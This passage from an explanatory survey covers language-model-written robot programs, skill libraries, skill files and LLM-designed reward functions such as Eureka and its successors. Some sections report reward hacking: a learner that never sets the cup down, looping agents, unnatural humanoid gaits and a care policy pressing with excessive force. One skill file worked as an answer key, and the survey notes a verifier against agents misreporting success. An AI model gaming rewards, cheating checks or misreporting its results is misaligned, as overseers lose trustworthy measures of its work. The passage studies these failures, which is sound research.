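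Jia and colleagues adapted both systems to their own arm, gave them the same model, and built simulated copies of the tasks for practice. ASPIRE's programs were also repaired further on the physical arm before the team froze them. The tasks were to fit together two pairs of machine parts, fit together four pairs, and build a pyramid from six blocks. The tightest fit left about 0.7 millimetres of clearance on each side.

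| Task | System | Simulated trials | Real trials | Minutes per successful run | Model cost per successful run | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pairs | Graph-as-Policy | 8/25 | 0/5 | – | – | not given |
| Two pairs | ASPIRE | 25/25 | 2/5 | 2.9 | $0 | 62 minutes, $18.90 |
| Two pairs | Agent as Policy | – | 5/5 | 9.2 | $4.47 | none |
| Four pairs | Graph-as-Policy | 1/25 | 0/10 | – | – | not given |
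| Four pairs | ASPIRE | 20/25 | 0/10 | – | – | not given |
| Four pairs | Agent as Policy | – | 8/10 | 37.2 | $16.62 | none |
| Pyramid | Graph-as-Policy | 3/25 | 0/10 | – | – | not given |
| Pyramid | ASPIRE | 25/25 | 1/10 | 9.2 | $0 | 272 minutes, $78.13 |
| Pyramid | Agent as Policy | – | 10/10 | 21.6 | $11.69 | none |

ASPIRE's programs were nearly perfect in simulation but rarely worked on the real arm, even after being repaired there. Jia and colleagues suggest that they failed because a fixed program could not adapt to new object positions or unexpected results. That is plausible, but they did not test it against other explanations, such as a small calibration error that the program repeated on every run.

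In one of the agent's runs, a four-pair assembly, a tube fell on its side when the agent let go of it, much like the cup that tips over. The agent detected the fall in the next image and picked the tube up with the gripper tilted by 15 degrees. It then lowered the tube until it stood upright and drew the gripper back to check that the tube was stable. For the insertion, it enlarged a camera image to check whether the pin was straight. The run took 48.6 minutes. The model spent 68% of that time planning and reasoning, and the arm was moving for less than a quarter of it.

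The team cut that overhead by letting the agent submit short sequences of measurements and movements at once. Each sequence is in effect a very small frozen program, and the agent checks the scene before writing the next. If a measurement fails or the arm misses its target, the sequence stops and the agent takes over again. With this change the four-pair assembly took 7.6 minutes instead of 37.2 and succeeded in all five trials. The pyramid took 10.0 minutes, close to the 9.2 minutes ASPIRE's frozen program took the one time it worked.

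### Why the rival results look so different

The samples in that comparison are small. The difference between two successes in five trials and five in five could easily be chance, but the difference between none in ten and eight in ten is unlikely to be. People judged whether each real trial succeeded. Other teams developed the two baselines, which may not have performed as well as they could after a competitor moved them to a new robot.

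Graph-as-Policy and ASPIRE report much better results in their own tests on physical robots. Graph-as-Policy filled 25 of 25 grocery orders, packed 28 of 30 items, and made popcorn on a stove in 18 of 20 attempts. ASPIRE's programs put a bowl on a plate in 20 of 20 trials, lifted a soda can in 19 of 20, and operated a drawer in 11 of 20.

Most of these tasks are easier. Jia and colleagues left out pick-and-place because it was too easy for their agent to be informative. Chen and colleagues also designed Graph-as-Policy for a narrower setting than a kitchen table. They assume that the workspace, robot and cameras are fixed, and that the designers know in advance which objects can appear and roughly where, so the agents can rehearse most of what will happen. The popcorn graph started at 33% success in simulation and reached 94% after the agents changed how the robot grasped the pan, set the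 detector to look for the handle, and adjusted where the robot put the pan down.

A frozen program can do precise work if a primitive handles the uncertainty. To plug in USB-C cables, Graph-as-Policy called a function that touches the socket and tries nearby positions until the plug slides in by more than three millimetres without much force. People had built this search into the function because they expected that the first attempt might miss. On a physical arm, 121 of 130 insertions succeeded. Longer jobs were still less reliable. A graph that had to fill all seven sockets in ascending order made 32 of 35 insertions but finished only two of its five runs.

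The strongest evidence for freezing comes from simulation. In Lu and colleagues' tests on LIBERO-PRO, the benchmark of modified tasks from the previous section, ASPIRE wrote one program per task and ran it unchanged on 50 layouts that it hadn't practised on. With Claude Opus 5.5, it averaged 99% over 80 tasks. CaP-Agent0 wrote a new program for every trial and mostly failed on the same benchmark, though it used older models. A frozen program can therefore work well, but the model has to debug it against enough variety first, and the practice has to resemble the place where the program will run. ASPIRE practised in the same simulator that was used for the tests.

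### How a skill library grows

Voyager, a 2023 agent that played the video game Minecraft, is the usual starting point for the history of skill libraries. Chen and colleagues describe a language model that wrote, refined and ran small game-playing programs and kept adding them to a library. The cycle has four steps, and most later systems keep them:

1. Write. The model writes a program for a new task.
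2. Test. The system runs the program, and the model revises it until a check shows that the task is done.
3. Store. The working version goes into the library, with a description of what it does.
4. Retrieve. When a new task arrives, the system finds entries that seem relevant and gives them to the model.

Testing is easy in a game because a program can look up what the player is holding, and mistakes matter little because nobody has to clean up after them. With robots, testing is harder and mistakes are more serious. ASPIRE is a later system that deals with both problems.

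In one of its simulated tasks, a wheeled robot had to pick up a radio from a table. It found the radio but never drove up to it. The record of primitive calls showed that the detector had worked but the path planner kept returning errors. The agent worked out that the program was choosing places to stand within about 20 centimetres of the table's edge, which the planner rejects because of the risk of collision. It rewrote the program to try several directions of approach, and the robot reached the radio.

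ASPIRE stored the repair rather than the radio program itself. When the planner keeps reporting errors near an obstacle, the stored advice is to try approaching the object from other sides before searching and grasping again. Each entry contains the symptom, the conditions under which the advice applies, the remedy and, where useful, a code sketch. CaP-Agent0's library held only finished functions.

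Before ASPIRE admits a skill, a second agent that took no part in the debugging tries the proposed entry on the original task, using some of the practice layouts, and marks it as sound, defective or untested. A coordinating agent then admits only entries whose success the second agent could reproduce and that seem useful beyond that task. This guards against an agent misreporting its own success, but it doesn't test the skill on the other tasks that will use it. Lu and colleagues also point out that the check happens only once, though some entries may become outdated or misleading as the library grows. Lu and colleagues found that retrieved skills can hurt performance on individual tasks.

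The library helped overall. Lu and colleagues had ASPIRE collect skills on 90 short tasks, then write one program for each of a set of longer, unfamiliar tasks, with no debugging. It succeeded 31% of the time, against 4% for CaP-Agent0, and its success rate rose with the number of tasks used to build the library. ASPIRE also retried five tasks on which it had initially done badly, this time with the full library. It improved on four, including one of the drawer tasks, where its successes rose from 0 to 36 out of 50. But the agents had more debugging time on the second attempt, so the gains can't be attributed to the library alone.

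Skills from simulation also saved work on a physical robot with different arms and software. The team gave a coding agent one relevant skill per task and compared it with an agent that had none.

| Task | Success without the skill | Success with it | Tokens without (millions) | Tokens with (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put bowl on plate | 20/20 | 20/20 | 8.7 | 5.1 |
| Lift soda can | 13/20 | 19/20 | 61.9 | 6.6 |
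| Open and push drawer | 0/20 | 11/20 | 334.9 | 81.7 |

The agent still had to adapt its program to the new robot in every case. The team chose the three skills to match the three tasks, so the experiment measures how much the right skill helps an agent that already has it. It doesn't measure how often an agent would pick that skill from a large library.

### Notes that one model leaves for another

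Jia and colleagues tried a looser kind of library, in which after each run the agent saved documents recording grasp and insertion settings that had worked, corrections, and programs worth reusing. On the pyramid, GPT-6 Astra finished 17.8% faster with four rounds of notes than with none, and used 30.9% fewer tokens. Times rose and fell between versions, but on both tasks tested, every version with notes was faster on average than the version without them.

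The team then gave Astra's notes on the two-pair assembly to GPT-5.6 Terra, a weaker OpenAI model that had completed the assembly once in five attempts in an earlier comparison. In five trials with the notes and five without, Terra succeeded more often with the notes, and its successful runs were about a third shorter. Astra had already made the discoveries, so Terra only had to apply them to new positions.

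Such notes describe particular objects, so an agent working with a different object has to determine which parts still apply. Talwar, Nijs and colleagues (2026) tested this with children's toys in *Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent*. Their agent used Qwen3.8-27B, an open model small enough to run on a single workstation, and controlled a physical arm with a camera on its wrist.

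The team prepared six written procedures, with some drafting help from Claude Code. Each described how to handle one object, such as stacking a blue cup on a larger blue cup or putting a red cylinder into the round hole of a shape sorter. The procedures were about 200 or 300 lines long. Under each step, they listed the measured values it relied on, such as a colour range or a grasp height, explained how to obtain them, and marked them as valid only for that object. Under its standing instructions, the agent was likewise to trust constants of the workspace, such as the height of the table, but remeasure anything specific to an object.

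The agent then had to handle cups of other colours and sizes, blocks of other shapes, and a whole set of rings. It completed 30 of 45 trials without help. It did best on the cup tasks, completing 20 of 25 trials. With the three shape-sorter blocks it completed 7 of 15, including only 1 of 5 with the triangular block. Talwar and colleagues did not run the agent without the procedures, so their experiment can't show how much the procedures contributed.

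Some failures came from a wrong assumption that the agent never rechecked. In one trial, it mistook the rectangular hole for the square one. It measured the clearance in nine different ways without checking whether it had the right hole, and pushed the cube harder and harder until the arm shut itself off.

When the team rearranged the objects and asked the agent to repeat tasks it had already solved, the agent took about half as long and used a third of the tokens. But it was still in the same session, with its whole conversation and all its scripts available, so this doesn't show that a fresh agent would benefit from stored notes. If the agent had reached its first success by a detour, it also tended to repeat part of that detour.

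### Skill files written by people and by models

Agents that work on computers now widely use stored procedures called skill files. Each is a folder with plain-language instructions and sometimes scripts or reference notes. The agent sees only a name and a short description until it opens the folder. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million skill files in public collections and tested whether they help.

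One benchmark has 87 tasks in areas such as finance, science and software, each with an automatic checker. The researchers tested 18 combinations of a model and the software around it, with and without curated skill files. The files raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by between 4 and 26 points, but success fell on 13 tasks. The files for those tasks often prescribed one complicated procedure without explaining when a simpler one would do. Short files worked much better than exhaustive ones, although only five tasks had exhaustive files.

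The average gain is probably an overestimate, because reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference and the team took its files from the best quarter of those available. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports that performance on these tasks dropped when agents had to choose which curated files to open, and dropped further when irrelevant files were added.

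Li, Liu and colleagues also had three of the combinations write their own skill files. One session of the model studied the task and wrote the files, and a fresh session then tried to solve the task with them. The results were worse than with no files at all:

| Model | No files | Files written by the model | Curated files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
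| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

In an earlier version of the benchmark, the loss was much smaller, with models using files they had written themselves averaging 1.3 points lower than models with no files, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills. Neither version found a benefit, but the two losses aren't directly comparable because some tasks and skills changed between versions, as *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) explains.

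Li, Liu and colleagues read a dozen of the runs to find out why. In most of them the second session never opened the files, so their content can't have affected the result. In one case, writing the file used up the time for the task. In another, the first session had written that a 3D scan used millimetres, called this a "critical gotcha", and included a script that converted the units. The second session ran the script without questioning it and submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. The curated file for the same task warned against that assumption. The team later changed the checker to accept the millimetre reading as well, so the instruction may have been more ambiguous than it looked. The clearest success was a kind of cheating, because the first session had listed the specific faults in the application and its file worked as an answer key.

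This seems to contradict the robot results, where notes and skills written by models helped. The difference may be when the model wrote them. In *SkillsBench*, the first session was told to write down a procedure without solving the task, so it recorded untested beliefs. In ASPIRE and Astra, the model wrote its skills or notes after trying something, seeing it fail, and finding what worked, and ASPIRE had a second agent reproduce the result. None of these studies compared the two methods on the same tasks.

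These studies also don't settle whether people write better skills than models. *SkillsBench* checked that people had written the task instructions but didn't check this for the curated skill files, and a model partly wrote Talwar and colleagues' procedures. The good files had all been selected or corrected by somebody.

### What storage saves and what it carries along

A frozen program becomes more worthwhile the more often it is reused. Jia and colleagues counted ASPIRE's entire preparation toward each successful run, which makes it look expensive, but an owner would spread that preparation over every later use. If the frozen programs had always worked, the one for the two-pair assembly would have recovered its model costs by the fifth run and its preparation time by the tenth. The pyramid program would have done so by the seventh and twenty-second runs. Compared with the faster version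 of the agent, the pyramid program would need 19 runs to recover the money and more than 300 to recover the time. A factory would easily reach that many runs, but most households never would.

People can also review a stored program before the robot moves and know that the same code will run tomorrow. An agent in the loop writes much of its code seconds or minutes before using it, so people can mostly review its decisions only afterwards, in the log. For a robot that repeats one job near people, these advantages of a stored program may matter more than the cost.

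But stored code keeps the assumptions of the situation it came from, and these can be hard to see. URAI's pick-and-place tool worked well on blocks, but when an agent used it on a shirt, it rejected every point because it treated the shirt as a rigid object too large to grip. With a person's guidance, the programming agent revised the tool seven times so that it could pinch cloth and release it above an already folded layer. Even then, the execution agents folded the shirt in only 5 of 40 episodes, mostly because they chose poor places to pinch. When a person chose the points instead, the same tool succeeded in 4 of 5 episodes.

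Talwar and colleagues' rule helps with such assumptions because it separates what to keep from what to measure again. In the cup program, the library can keep the table height but should drop the grasp width, which is specific to one cup. The rule doesn't cover the 15 centimetres that the program keeps between the cup and the edge. That number is a guess about what the speaker meant by "safer", and the robot can't update it by measuring anything on the table.

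## Reward functions written as code

A language model can also write reward code and leave a learning algorithm to work out the movement, so the model doesn't have to choose a grasp, path or speed. This suits tasks that are easy to describe but hard to program, such as twirling a pen between the fingers of a robot hand.

One drawback of searching over reward functions is that evaluating each reward program takes a full training run, with thousands of policy updates. Kumar's system needed only one trial per model call because the model rewrote the controller directly. Kumar expects a search over reward functions to reach higher final performance where large-scale training is feasible.

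Mistakes also have different consequences in policy code and reward code. The 15 centimetres in the cup program is a guess, but the robot acts on it only once. If the same number is in reward code, a learner tries thousands of behaviours and keeps whichever score highest, including ones nobody intended. More training can make this worse, because the learner has more chances to find behaviours that exploit the mistake.

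### A cup that never gets put down

Suppose the model writes this reward function for the cup:

```python
def reward(cup):
    if cup.just_set_down:
        return 1.0      # the episode ends here
    if cup.held and cup.distance_to_edge > 0.15:
        return 0.05     # encouragement on the way
    return 0.0
```

The reward of 1 is for completing the task. A learner that starts with random movements might go days without setting a cup down, and it would learn nothing from rewards that were all zero. The 0.05 is shaping, an extra reward for intermediate progress, and it looks small enough to be harmless.

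Learners usually count later rewards for less than immediate ones. With a discount of 0.99, a reward that arrives *t* steps from now counts for 0.99 to the power *t* of its value. If the robot is already holding the cup away from the edge, setting it down at once is worth 1. Holding it forever is worth

0.05 + 0.05 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.99² + … = 0.05 / (1 − 0.99) = 0.05 / 0.01 = 5.

Holding the cup for *n* steps and then setting it down is worth 5 − 4 × 0.99ⁿ. This value rises from 1 towards 5 as *n* grows, so the learner never puts the cup down. A time limit doesn't fix this, because in a 200-step episode the best policy still holds the cup until the last moment. Setting the cup down promptly would be the better choice only if the bonus were below 0.01 a step, which a reader can't tell from the number 0.05 alone.

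*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case in which an agent playing a boat-racing game got reward for collecting items as well as for winning. It circled a small area, collecting the same items over and over, and never finished the race.

### Bonuses that cancel out

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a form of shaping that avoids this problem. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, give the formula:

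F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here F is the bonus for one step, γ is the discount, s is the situation before the step and s′ is the situation after it. The potential Φ is a number the designer assigns to each situation, with higher numbers for more promising ones. The learner therefore gets a bonus for moving to a better situation, but no further bonus for being in a good one.

For the cup, let Φ be 0.5 while the robot holds it and 0 otherwise.

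| Step | Φ before | Φ after | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the cup up | 0 | 0.5 | 0.99 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.495 |
| Keep holding it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.005 |
| Put it down | 0.5 | 0 | 0.99 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 |

A robot that picks the cup up and holds it forever gets a bonus of 0.495 at once and then loses 0.005 on every later step. With discounting, those losses add up to 0.005 × 0.99 / 0.01 = 0.495, so the bonuses sum to exactly 0. They also sum to 0 if the robot puts the cup down after ten steps or after a thousand. These behaviours therefore differ only in the reward of 1 for setting the cup down, which is worth more the sooner it comes because of discounting.

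In general, if the potential is 0 once the episode is over, then after discounting, the γΦ(s′) from each step cancels the −Φ(s) from the next. This leaves only the potential of the starting state, which is the same whatever the robot does. The bonuses therefore can't change which behaviour is best, but they help the robot learn by rewarding it when it first picks up a cup, long before it first sets one down properly.

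This protects only against bad shaping. A robot that empties the cup over the laptop first would still collect the reward of 1.

Language models don't normally write rewards in this form, and Wang and colleagues did not require theirs to. They point out that a bonus the robot can earn only once is safer than one it earns on every step, although even a one-time bonus can change which behaviour the learner prefers. Yang and colleagues, writing about training language models, argue that each added shaping term gives the policy one more thing to exploit. A reward given only for success is harder to exploit but also harder to learn from.

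### From preset terms to whole programs

The first systems gave the model little room for such mistakes. In *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023) wrote a set of simple reward terms in advance and had GPT-4 choose only their weights and targets. One term penalised the difference between the height of a robot's body and a target height.

GPT-4 first expanded the instruction into a description of the motion by filling in a template that the team had written for that type of robot, then turned the description into code that set the parameters. An optimiser simulated possible movements a short way ahead, carried out the first step of the best one, and planned again from there, without training a policy. Users saw the result straight away and could correct it. In one demonstration, four instructions in a row got a simulated four-legged robot to stand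 up and do a moonwalk.

The system solved about 90% of 17 simulated tasks, which were divided between the four-legged robot and an arm with a five-fingered hand. A version of Liang and colleagues' Code as Policies solved about 50%, but it had few primitives. For the four-legged robot, it had three primitives, which turned the robot towards a given direction, made it walk, and set its joint angles.

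The written description of the motion helped most when an instruction left out a step. Without it, GPT-4 often responded to an instruction to open a drawer with a reward for the drawer being open but none for the hand approaching the handle. The team also tested pushing and grasping on a real arm. The optimiser tended to find movements too agile for the hardware, so the team added a reward term that favoured steady ones.

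Preset terms keep a reward function well behaved, but the model can't express anything the terms don't cover. In this system, it couldn't reward reaching first and lifting later because the terms stayed the same throughout. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) let GPT-4 write the entire function, including conditions that change the reward from one stage to the next. The prompt described the simulator as a set of Python classes, listed some useful functions, and sometimes included an expert's reward function for a related task. The system ran each program and returned any error messages to GPT-4 until the program worked, which cut the share of broken programs from 10% to almost none.

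The team then trained policies with the generated code on 17 manipulation tasks and compared them with policies trained on experts' reward functions. On 13 tasks, the first group did about as well or better in success rate and speed of learning. Some of the improvements came from changing the task. In a door-opening task, GPT-4 left out the experts' last stage, in which the robot steadies the door, and the policy learned faster without it. The policy still passes the benchmark's test, though it might not satisfy someone who needs the door to stay still.

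People could correct a learned behavior after watching a video of it. When told to make a simulated four-legged robot lie down, the system trained it to lie upside down. The researchers, acting as users, commented that the torso should be the other way round, GPT-4 rewrote the reward, and the next policy lay down as they wanted. When GPT-4 had an expert example to build on in its first draft, comments raised the success rate for cube stacking from zero to nearly 100% within two rounds. Comments helped less when the first draft was weaker. Each comment required another training run, which took between half an hour and ten hours.

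### Eureka's loop

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, replaced the comments with statistics from training, so that the loop could run unattended.

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any reward function, and writes 16 reward programs.
2. A learner trains a policy under each program that runs.
3. A task metric, a separate measure of whether the policy did the task, scores each policy. The system keeps the program behind the best one.
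4. The system summarises that program's training run in text, listing the task metric and the value of each component of the reward at regular intervals.
5. GPT-4 reads the summary and writes 16 modified versions of the winner, which go back to step 2.

The team ran five searches of five rounds each per task, for a total of up to 400 training runs. This was practical because their simulator runs on graphics processors and can speed up training by as much as a thousand times.

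The summary in step 4 gives the model evidence of why a reward function failed, which the metric alone does not show. If one component barely changes during training, the learner is probably getting no useful signal from it, and the model can rescale or replace it. In one series of revisions for a task in which a hand rotates an object, GPT-4 changed a constant, rewrote the term for the distance between fingers and object, and added a penalty for spinning too fast. When Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the metric, the average score on the nine tasks tested fell by 28.6%. Writing 32 first drafts also did worse than writing 16 and then revising the best.

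The Eureka team compared its reward functions with those written by the researchers who had designed the benchmarks. Eureka matched or beat the human functions on 24 of 29 tasks: all nine in one benchmark and 15 of 20 in another, where a pair of robot hands handles objects. This result is usually summarized as Eureka beating human experts on 83% of tasks, but that figure also counts ties. The learner's settings had been tuned to suit the human reward functions, which favoured the experts. But Eureka chose its best reward functions from dozens of candidates by the same metric that decided the comparison, while the human functions stayed as they were, which favoured Eureka.

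Eureka's best-known result is a simulated hand that spins a pen. The hand first learned to turn the pen to random orientations, then trained with the same reward function on the sequence of orientations that makes up a spin. It learned to spin the pen for many cycles in a row, while a policy trained on spinning from the start never completed a single cycle.

### Who supplies the task metric

In all 29 comparisons, the benchmark supplied the metric. For the two-handed tasks, the metric is 1 if the hands completed the task and 0 if they didn't. GPT-4 never had to decide what counts as turning a cup by 180 degrees, because the benchmark already had a test for it. Eureka automates converting a test that is hard to learn from into a reward that is easy to learn from. Of the four jobs that people kept in the 1980s, people using Eureka still do part of the last one, judging whether the result is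 what the adviser meant.

Nobody has written a test for whether a robot has followed the instruction "Move the cup somewhere safer". A language model could write one too, but the test would then contain the model's guess about what "safer" means.

Because a metric can miss what people want, Ma and colleagues tried replacing the automatic summaries with a person's comments on a running humanoid. Twenty people then compared videos of this runner and the one from the ordinary search, without knowing which was which. A large majority preferred the runner trained on comments, which was slower but had the steadier gait the commenter had asked for.

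People can also supply the reward function from which the search starts. When an expert did so, the search did better than both Eureka alone and the expert's function, even where that function was poor. Ma and colleagues suggest that human designers are good at knowing which quantities matter, such as the distance from fingertip to object, but worse at combining them into a reward.

### Eureka's successors

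By 2026 there were more than a dozen successors, most of them tested on different tasks with different learners. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers from the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, ran six published methods, including Eureka, in one framework on 21 simulated tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward function, and nearly all the methods had the same training budget.

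The strongest published method was REvolve. It keeps several groups of reward functions going at once and crosses their members, where Eureka refines a single winner. No other method consistently beat the rest. The team then switched on 30 individual design choices, one at a time, and only four clearly helped:

- testing the policy from the point in training at which it earned most under its own reward
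- summarising the feedback before the model reads it
- scoring candidates by task success
- showing the model its last four exchanges

The researchers then tried 24 variations of RDA on four tasks. In RDA, a vision-language model watches the policy and rates how far it has completed the task. The resulting method, ERA-U, ranked second across all 21 tasks. First place went to ERA-S, which differs only in ranking candidates by the benchmark's own reward. ERA-S is the strongest successor to Eureka in these comparisons, though its designers expect further search to beat it easily. Like Eureka, it depends on a measure that people wrote.

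Repeated revision mattered less in these tests than Eureka's results would suggest. With a total of 16 candidates, Eureka did about as well on seven of ten tasks whether it wrote them all at once or wrote one per round, revising each time. Feedback between rounds helped on the other three, which were harder. Most of the generated functions were weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjusted the weights. A stronger model may write better first drafts than GPT-4 did in 2023, but this is uncertain because the learner and tasks also differed and the researchers used only one model.

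### From the simulator to a real robot

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes how DrEureka, a 2024 extension of Eureka by many of the same researchers, prepares policies for a real robot in three steps. First, the prompt for the reward search also asks for stable, smooth motion, because a simulated robot can't break itself and training wouldn't otherwise favor gentle movement. Second, the system varies each physical quantity in the simulator, such as friction, to find the range over which the resulting policy still works. Third, the language model chooses ranges within those limits for another round of training, in which the simulator picks values at random so that the policy doesn't depend on any one value. The team then compares the resulting policies on the real robot.

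In this approach, the language model writes both the reward and the training conditions. RoboForge, presented by Li, He and colleagues in *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026), adds a reference motion for the robot. Its agent, GPT-6 Astra, writes the motion, rewards the learner for following it, studies the trained policy in simulation, and then revises the motion, the reward or both.

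For 19 tasks on four robots, 57 people rated videos of the behaviour. RoboForge averaged 3.97, compared with 3.60 for a version that kept the first reference motion and 2.10 for a scaled-down Eureka-style search with no reference motion. Most of the gain therefore came from having a motion to imitate, which means the language model again decides part of how the robot does the task.

Revising the motion still helped with harder movements. When a gorilla-shaped robot attempted a handstand, it only lifted its rear legs under the Eureka-style policy, and under the policy with the fixed motion its legs swung outwards and it lost its balance. RoboForge's revised motion folded the legs inwards before the robot tipped over, and the handstand succeeded. The team built the robot and ran some of the learned behaviours on it.

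### How generated rewards fail

Wang and colleagues studied reward functions that don't work. They mostly used MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In one of these, DoorKey-8×8, an agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal behind it. It gets a reward only at the goal. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, wrote code that added bonuses to that reward.

In the one-shot condition, the model wrote one reward program and the learner trained on it for 3,000 attempts. In the refinement condition, the learner first trained for 500 attempts, and simple rules then checked the results. If success was low, a high reward triggered a warning about bonuses that pile up, and a low reward triggered a warning that the bonuses were too weak. The model then received its old code, the training results, any warnings and a fixed list of common mistakes, and it could revise the code up to three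 times before the full training. The figures are average success rates over ten repetitions.

| Task | No shaping | One-shot | Refined | Human-written shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

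On DoorKey-8×8, refined shaping and human-designed shaping each turned a nearly impossible task into an easy one. On KeyCorridor, refined shaping did far better than the human version, though results varied a lot between runs. On LavaGap and FourRooms, the learner did better without shaping.

One recurring failure is what Wang and colleagues call reward flooding, in which a bonus on every step outweighs the reward for the task. A program for DoorKey-8×8 gave a reward of 0.02 for each step forward. The agent walked in circles, collected a high reward, and reached the goal about 5% of the time. Another program gave 0.01 for each step the agent held the key. When the model replaced this bonus with a reward for new progress across the grid, success in short test runs rose from 29% to 67%. A further revision raised it to 78%, and the final program reached 99% after full training.

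The other common failure was misunderstanding the interface. MiniGrid numbers its actions, and 0 means "turn left", but the model could mistake the numbers for directions of travel. Other programs read fields that the simulator didn't provide. When Wang and colleagues put a complete description of the interface in the prompt, every program they then tested used the interface correctly, so this failure came from what the prompt had left out. A few programs also gave bonuses too small to guide the learner, but these cases were hard to tell apart from training that had failed for other reasons.

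On DoorKey-8×8, success depended mostly on which reward program the model wrote. Ten training runs with the same program had success rates with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, compared with 47.5 points across ten different programs. A more careful test paired each of five programs with each of five random seeds for the learner, and the choice of program accounted for 96% of the variance, with an uncertainty interval from 66% to 100%. The share was 50% on KeyCorridor, with an interval from 0 to 90%, 19% for a simulated arm that reaches for a target, and 7% for a hopping robot. A failure on DoorKey-8×8 therefore usually means a bad program, which can be repaired. On the robot tasks, a better program would probably make less difference.

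### Revision or a better first prompt

Debugging may not account for all of the increase from 31.2% to 86.7% on KeyCorridor, because refinement also gave the model more information, more attempts and more training. Wang and colleagues ran controls to separate these factors.

| Condition | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping, with as many attempts as refinement used | 4.7% | 12.9% |
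| Refinement with numbers only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Refinement with numbers and the list of common mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Full refinement, with warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |
| Best of three independent drafts | 92.3% | 60.1% |

Extra training alone barely helped. On KeyCorridor, telling the model that its results were poor and asking for something better also barely helped, and most of the improvement came from the list of common mistakes. The warnings about the particular program may have helped further, but ten repetitions were too few to tell. The team also could not show that full refinement beat the best of three independent drafts.

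The first prompt could just as well have included the list. In a stricter comparison, using three models on two tasks, the team gave the one-shot condition the same list and a complete description of the interface, then let the model refine that first draft.

| Model | Task | Informed first draft | After refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
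| Claude Opus 5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

Refinement did better in five of the six comparisons, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Results varied so much between repetitions that the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. Even in the most promising case, Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, refinement improved only four of the ten runs and left six unchanged. A simpler procedure, in which Haiku wrote two drafts, kept the better one and revised it twice without any warnings, did at least as well as the diagnostic version on both tasks. Much of the original gain therefore seems to have come from information the first prompt could have included.

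The warnings could also do harm. In a small test with three repetitions, removing the rule against piled-up bonuses raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%, which suggests that the rule had been flagging reward functions that worked. The rule also failed badly on two simulated robots, one that runs and one that hops. Those tasks have no pass mark, so the recorded success rate was always zero while the reward reached the hundreds or thousands. The rule flagged reward hacking every time, and the model responded by removing useful terms. Fixing the rule stopped the false alarms but didn't reliably improve results. The hopping robot did much better with its ordinary reward and a longer training run.

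### When the metric can be gamed

In MiniGrid, success is clear because the agent either reaches the goal or doesn't. For a robot that is supposed to walk or care for a patient, the test of success can itself be wrong. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers watched videos of the trained policies and rated whether each one completed its task and whether it did so naturally.

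The raters' judgments of success had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark's on tabletop tasks such as opening drawers, but only 0.36 on a set of care tasks and 0.26 on a simulated humanoid. Nine of the 67 humanoid policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. To check that the learning algorithm wasn't the cause, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped along facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned about as much reward as the learned policies.

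In one care task, scratching a patient's itch, a policy trained on generated reward code scored well on the benchmark's reward for the task but poorly on a separate reward for what patients prefer. At one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

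## Ambiguous instructions

Policy code and reward code both contain values that the speaker never gave but could have given if asked. The instruction "Move the cup somewhere safer" leaves out several kinds of information.

An instruction is ambiguous when its words fit two or more things or meanings. If there are two cups on the table, "the cup" could mean either one, and the speaker can clarify by saying "the blue one".

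An instruction is vague when it depends on a word with no sharp boundary. A cup at the edge of a table is clearly unsafe and one in the middle is clearly safer, but there is no exact distance from the edge at which a cup becomes safe. A speaker asked for the distance in centimetres probably has no number in mind, but could look at a proposed spot and say whether it will do.

A missing parameter is a value that the action needs but the instruction leaves out. The `put_down` function needs a place, and "somewhere" doesn't name one. The speaker might answer "on the shelf", which was not an option in the cup program.

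A clarifying question can resolve all of these ambiguities, but nobody thinks to ask about facts that people don't think to mention. Whether an instruction is ambiguous also depends on the scene. Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) point out in *AmbiK* that "Pick up the cup" is clear in a kitchen with one cup and ambiguous in a kitchen with three.

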